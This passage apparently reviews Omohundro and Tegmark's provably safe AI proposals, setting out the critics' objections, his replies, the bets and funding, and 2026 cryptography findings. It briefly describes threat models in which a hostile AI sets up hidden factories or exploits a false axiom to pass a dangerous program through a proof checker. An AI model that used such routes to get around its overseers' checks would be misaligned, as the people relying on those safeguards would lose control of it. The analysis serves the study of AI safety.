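Goldhaber and Omohundro also described a hopeful scenario that depended on people as well as AI. In 2025, groups would adapt Meta's next open model, Llama 4, to write verified software and hardware. Organisations would give it their existing code and documents and get back verified replacements, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". Chipmakers would then produce GPUs that run only constrained AI models.

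The vulnerability counts for 2026 point in the opposite direction. Many of the newly found flaws had presumably been there for years, so the counts do not mean that software has become worse. They suggest that the main response has been to find flaws and patch them one by one, which is slow. In a public ledger of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Replacing old code with proven code would remove whole classes of flaw at once, but someone has to write the specifications first.

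The response to the proposal in 2024 disappointed Omohundro. That September he said that OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model to work through a problem at length before answering, might be the enabling event he had been waiting for. Provers have since improved, but the provable infrastructure has not been built.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million over three to five years, or about £12 million to £20 million a year, to its Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple. EA Crux Project calls this the largest government investment aimed specifically at provably safe AI. It is substantial compared with total spending on AI safety, which an estimate cited by Tegmark and Omohundro projected at less than $150 million for 2023. But it is far smaller than the sums they thought might be justified, since they ask in their paper whether human survival is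 worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion.

Private investors have put more money into companies that build provers. Omohundro noted in *Regulating AGI* that Harmonic, which aims to do mathematics and produce verified software for safety-critical uses, had reached a valuation of $875 million, and that Axiom was raising money at a $300 million valuation. These companies could supply the tools for his plan, but the investments don't commit anyone to building chips that block unproved programs.

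Judged by the 2024 scenario, the expectation of provable infrastructure was not met. Omohundro might object to this judgment, because he told the commenters he was saying that the projects should happen, not predicting that they would. He also told them he suspected the big shifts would come only after AI had caused disasters.

He and Goldhaber had tried to estimate that wait by citing a 29 per cent chance, from the prediction market Manifold, of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026. They recommended having plans ready for the public demand that would follow. The figure did not fit their purpose very well, because *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* is about whether a single event will make several major AI developers change direction sharply and put much more effort into alignment. An AI attack that brought down a power grid might create enormous demand for secure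 infrastructure without having that effect, and a warning shot could come from an event unrelated to infrastructure. The market's estimate had fallen to 18 per cent by December 2025.

A bet on one of the suggested projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, will produce a clearer result. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to co-author a broader 2024 paper on guaranteed safety, bet $10,000 against another commenter's $1,000 that the project would not work. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has formally verified a design against mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three copies. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one of the locks.

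At those stakes, the other bettor needed about a 9 per cent chance of winning to break even. He later put his chance below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. Omohundro declined to bet.

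## Whether it can be done: the critics and his replies

The title of the 2023 paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". In the text, Tegmark and Omohundro make a slightly weaker claim, that proof appears to be the only hope for a *guaranteed* solution. They accept that infrastructure might be safe even if nobody has proved it. But people would then have to rely on evidence, which a hostile AI can fake, so they ask supporters of other approaches to explain how those guarantee success. Someone who thinks a guarantee is unattainable, and that we will have to accept a good chance of success instead, can reject this demand.

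### The argument from completeness

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which they also used to justify chips that block every unproved program. A model of a set of axioms T is any situation in which all the axioms are true. The theorem implies that if a statement S has no proof from T, then S is false in at least one model of T. Suppose T describes a computer and S is the statement that it never releases a secret key. If S has no proof, then the computer releases the key in at least one situation that fits the description, and they conclude that an attacker could bring that situation about.

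The step from "some situation" to "this computer" works only if the description is complete. Suppose T describes the gears of a lock but omits the steel plate that covers them. The real lock may be safe, but nobody can prove from T that a wire won't open it, because T also fits a lock with no plate. A complete description of a machine with finitely many states removes this problem, because a list of all the states the machine can reach would show whether any of them is bad.

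A list of every possible state is short only for very small devices. A device with three bits of memory has eight states. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, which gives about 10^2466 states, far more than Lloyd's limit of 10^122 operations for the entire universe since the big bang. The theorem guarantees that a proof exists, but the proof may be too long for anyone to find or write down.

Omohundro replies that engineers can choose what they build, so they only have to verify software that they have designed to be verified. They don't have to verify software in general, which Turing showed to be impossible. A well-chosen property can also have a short proof even when checking it by simulation would never end. One of his examples was a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, which obeys m × a = −k × x, where x is its position and a its acceleration. Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is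 its velocity. The energy changes at the rate v × (m × a + k × x), which is zero, so E stays constant. Since ½mv² is never negative, ½kx² can never exceed E. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and one joule of energy, the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from the centre, however long it swings.

A commenter doubted that complex systems built from neural networks have any such simplification. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would be hard to predict in detail, but thought people could still prove that it stays within limits. The spring proof also holds only if nobody touches the weight, because a push adds energy and moves the limit.

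### Models and the world

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a long critique centred on the gap between models and the world. He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that its design had no bugs for any permitted input, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cited one analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of a Mars mission, which leaves about 80 per cent that such a proof doesn't address.

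Dickson wrote that no engineered system in the physical world has the kind of guarantee the proposal needs. A commenter offered as a counterexample ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers formally verified in 2015. Another reader pointed out that the proof covers only part of the problem and assumes that the planes respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. The proof is useful, but it has the same limit as the one for the rover.

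Some people who are very worried about superintelligence share this doubt. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

Omohundro disputed Dickson's premise about physics. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known theory describes everything in ordinary experience, up to energies of about 10^11 electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than ten electronvolts. A commenter replied that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not work out what kinds of ice form under pressure. The equations may therefore be right and still be far too hard to use, which was enough for Dickson's argument.

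Omohundro had a better answer in engineering, where people rely on models at a higher level. The world has about five million bridges, and collapses are rare enough to make the news. If engineers wrote their design rules in Lean, an AI could design a bridge and prove that it follows them. A critic objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that he could easily design one that followed the rules and fell down. Omohundro agreed that today's rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. A proof of compliance would still be useful because it would stop a careless or corrupt builder from ignoring the rules, but stopping a hostile designer would require much better rules.

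### Dangerous DNA

The critics concentrated on DNA because the 2023 paper called for synthesis machines that require a proof of safety. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of the life of one deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes.

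Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who bet against the provable lock, reached the same conclusion in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said the proposal requires something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that biologists don't yet know what all the DNA in a human body is.

Omohundro replied that the critics had the proposal backwards. He meant that if a system really does guarantee some property, a proof of it exists, and people gain a lot by writing it down. He wasn't claiming that formal methods can find the rule for any kind of safety people might want. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any sequence without a signature from a regulator or a government database of safe sequences. It wouldn't need to predict disease, and the proof would show only that nobody can bypass the signature check.

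This answers the objection about biology by giving up the 2023 paper's stronger claim of designs "provably safe for humans". The coarse rule also blocks every new sequence, even a harmless one, until somebody approves it. In a comment on the 2024 list of projects, Hatfield-Dodds proposed the exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that prevents unsafe outcomes without stopping the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on gene drives and biosecurity.

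### Probabilities and attackers

Omohundro also accepted that nobody can prevent every physical failure. He wanted provable bounds on how often failures happen and how much damage they do. Dickson thought a guarantee that still allowed a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest. He was right about that number, but a bound can be far lower. If machines fail on at most one job in a billion and together do a million jobs a year, the chance of any failure in a year is at most one in 1,000.

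The calculation assumes that failures happen by chance. A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects raised this issue, and Omohundro replied by distinguishing random events that an adversary can influence from those it can't. For example, engineers know how steel beams behave, but an attacker who tampers with the beams' manufacture can make them fail in ways the engineers' figures don't allow for. He proposed including those vulnerabilities in the model too.

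A commenter with experience of chip design wrote that engineers can formally verify only small parts of a chip. He or she suggested testing AI thoroughly instead, perhaps with a check that the tests had switched every neuron in a network on and off. One team had needed seven and a half hours of computing to prove a single division circuit correct. Omohundro again answered that attackers look for the strange inputs nobody tried. A proof may take hours to find, but people can reuse it in every larger design that contains the circuit.

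An attack called Rowhammer supports both sides. A program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring cells, which can expose cryptographic keys. A proof about the software would not have prevented this, because it assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Omohundro saw the attack as a case for more formal methods. Engineers would model the electrical effects, identify dangerous access patterns, and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably avoid them. That would deal with Rowhammer, but engineers can't model an effect that nobody has discovered.

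### Guarding a system and certifying an AI

Another commenter, who likes proof-carrying code, accepted that a programmer could one day prove a program secure against almost any attack, but saw a separate problem in proving that it won't harm other systems. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server on the internet. To rule that out, the proof would need to describe every system that the program might affect.

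Omohundro narrowed the aim when he replied to a similar question. He said he was focused on making infrastructure safe against AI attacks, which means proving things about the database server and not about everything that might contact it. This also partly answers Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who doubted, before the 2023 paper, that provably safe AGI was feasible, because the proofs don't have to cover the attacking AI.

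The narrower aim protects only what people have rebuilt. A commenter pointed out that a hostile AGI could set up its own hidden factories. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". The end states he had designed require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the years before that would be the most dangerous.

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use. He likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much, and he had further objections to certifying the AI itself. Even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Computers also round numbers, so a proof that treats them as exact does not apply.

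Proofs usually handle rounding by tracking a range that must contain the true value, and the ranges can grow until they are useless. In Omohundro's example, x lies between 0 and 1, so x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as unrelated computes a range from −1 to 1. Better methods track such connections, but the computation they need can rise steeply with the size of the network. Omohundro proposed avoiding the problem by having the AI write a separate program.

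Hatfield-Dodds doubted that such programs would be good enough. He expected machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the things machine learning does best, so people would keep using it and still have to deal with the risks. He also did not think that people could stay safe by building only tools, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and sending the answer to a robot.

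Omohundro argues that an AI that can't prove its program safe shouldn't act in a dangerous setting. This is a reasonable rule for a regulator, but it gives a company no reason to accept a worse product while its competitors ignore the rule. The proposal therefore needs almost universal enforcement before it can work commercially.

### When an assumption is false

Omohundro himself raised a serious weakness in August 2024. He wrote that people can add any belief they like to their axioms, but that a false belief can undo every guarantee that depends on it.

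His example was cryptography. Cryptographers have shown that many of their systems are secure if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, so cryptographers add their existence as an axiom. Public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret, needs riskier assumptions. One is that factoring large numbers is hard, which would not be true for a large quantum computer.

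A proof of this kind has the form "if A, then S", where A is the assumption and S is the safety property. If A is false, the proof is still valid, but S may be true or false.

The consequences are worse for a system that accepts proofs from an untrusted AI. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so if A is an axiom and the AI can prove that A is false, it can prove anything, including that a dangerous program is safe. The proof checker would accept the proof because every step is valid. Moving A out of the axioms and into the statement doesn't help, since "if A, then S" is true for every S when A is false.

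This stopped being hypothetical in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in internet cryptography. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency, and are not an immediate threat to the public.

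The announcement bears out Omohundro's warning, because people had relied on mathematical assumptions that were weaker than they thought, and AI helped reveal the weakness. The announcement does not show that his hardware scheme fails, since the scheme isn't tied to a particular algorithm and could use the newer standards.

A chip can check a program's proof using logic alone, but other parts of the scheme depend on cryptography. These include signed DNA orders, the tokens for throttled AI, a device's proof of its identity, and the short certificates that Omohundro later proposed as a substitute for long proofs. If one of the cryptographic algorithms were broken, an attacker might forge a permission even though every proof about the device remained valid.

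Replacing the algorithm would take time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and Omohundro notes that hardware costs much more to change than software. New algorithms can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was using HAWK.

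Omohundro advised making as few unproven assumptions as possible, and he pointed to "information-theoretic" cryptography, which doesn't rely on any problem being hard to compute. The simplest example adds a random secret key to a message, bit by bit. Every possible message fits the encrypted text equally well under some key, so no amount of computing power can find the right one. But the key must be as long as the message and must never be reused. Information-theoretic cryptography also can't provide a signature that anyone can check against a public key, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one passed. Omohundro's devices would need such signatures, so they can't avoid unproven assumptions altogether.

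### The narrower proposals

By the time of these exchanges, Omohundro had already co-authored a more flexible version. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Omohundro and Tegmark, sets out three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm, and the model is supposed to allow for uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

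This answers the complaint that the proposal demands absolute certainty. It also makes the gap between model and world explicit, though Hatfield-Dodds said it only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall bound is then just over 1 per cent, and a better proof would hardly lower it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty in a footnote, writing that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

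Goldhaber and Omohundro's list from August 2024 is more modest and more concrete. Its projects include a formal model of mechanical engineering, a library of specifications and a demonstration that an attacker with stated abilities can't push a system into a stated unsafe condition. None of these requires a simulation of the human body or a proof about a language model, so the list avoids the most damaging objections. But it also leaves out some of the worst dangers. A commenter with experience of cryptographic proofs noted that it does nothing about bioweapons designed by AI, and that cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler ideas. Omohundro replied that only the first stage was meant to be so modest.

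Even the lock on the list needs a careful definition. A commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable cuts would count as a pick. Omohundro wanted a lock that could withstand that too. In ordinary locks, the part that senses the key's shape also checks whether the key is correct, and lockpickers exploit this. He suggested separating these functions, so that the part an attacker can reach holds no information about the correct key.

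The post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* applies the same approach in a setting full of people. It builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). An unverified neural network would drive, and a simple verified program would block any action that broke the rules. Engineers would separately estimate how often the sensors fail.

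One rule sets the minimum gap between two cars. It assumes that the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts and then brakes gently, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, then brakes at 4, and needs about 65 metres to stop. The front car brakes at 8 and needs 25, so the rear car must stay about 40 metres behind. If a slippery patch limits the rear car's braking to 3, the gap must be about 59 metres. The proof for the 40-metre gap is still correct because it assumes braking at 4, but the cars may collide.

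A commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* made this objection about slippery roads, and also complained that the rules assume pedestrians behave reasonably. The post had stated that cars following the rules would "only have accidents" if their sensors were wrong. Its author changed "have" to "cause", and argued that a driver who doesn't cause accidents is safe even if others can still hit him. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argued in the comments that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because no system can reliably recognise everything new. The author agreed, and added "modulo assumptions" to the title at Dietterich's suggestion.

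The result is a guarantee about a narrow kind of fault, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network. It was still disputed whether the verified program could allow enough actions for the car to drive well. Fault is also a much better standard for cars than for AGI, because knowing that someone else had broken the rules would do little to help the victims of an AGI catastrophe.

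In his November 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro proposed a provable contract as the gatekeeper between an AI and the world, so that every action would need a proof. He wrote that the harm from models generally comes from what they do in the world, not from running them. This is a change from 2023, when he wanted chips that would refuse to run unproved programs at all. The gatekeeper still needs secure hardware, but perhaps not on every computer, and he suggested looking for designs that require people to trust only some of the machines.

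The essay answers Hatfield-Dodds's point about weights, because the gatekeeper never inspects the model's internals. It doesn't overcome his point about competition, because the AI must find a proof for everything it does. Omohundro limits the method to "any constraint that can be precisely stated", so the commenter's problem of harm to unknown systems remains unsolved.

He suggested that bodies such as NIST could write contracts for many users to share. Even a shared contract would need careful reading. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, machine-checked proofs are "highly sensitive to how you've formulated the theorem statement", and checking the statement often takes a human expert.
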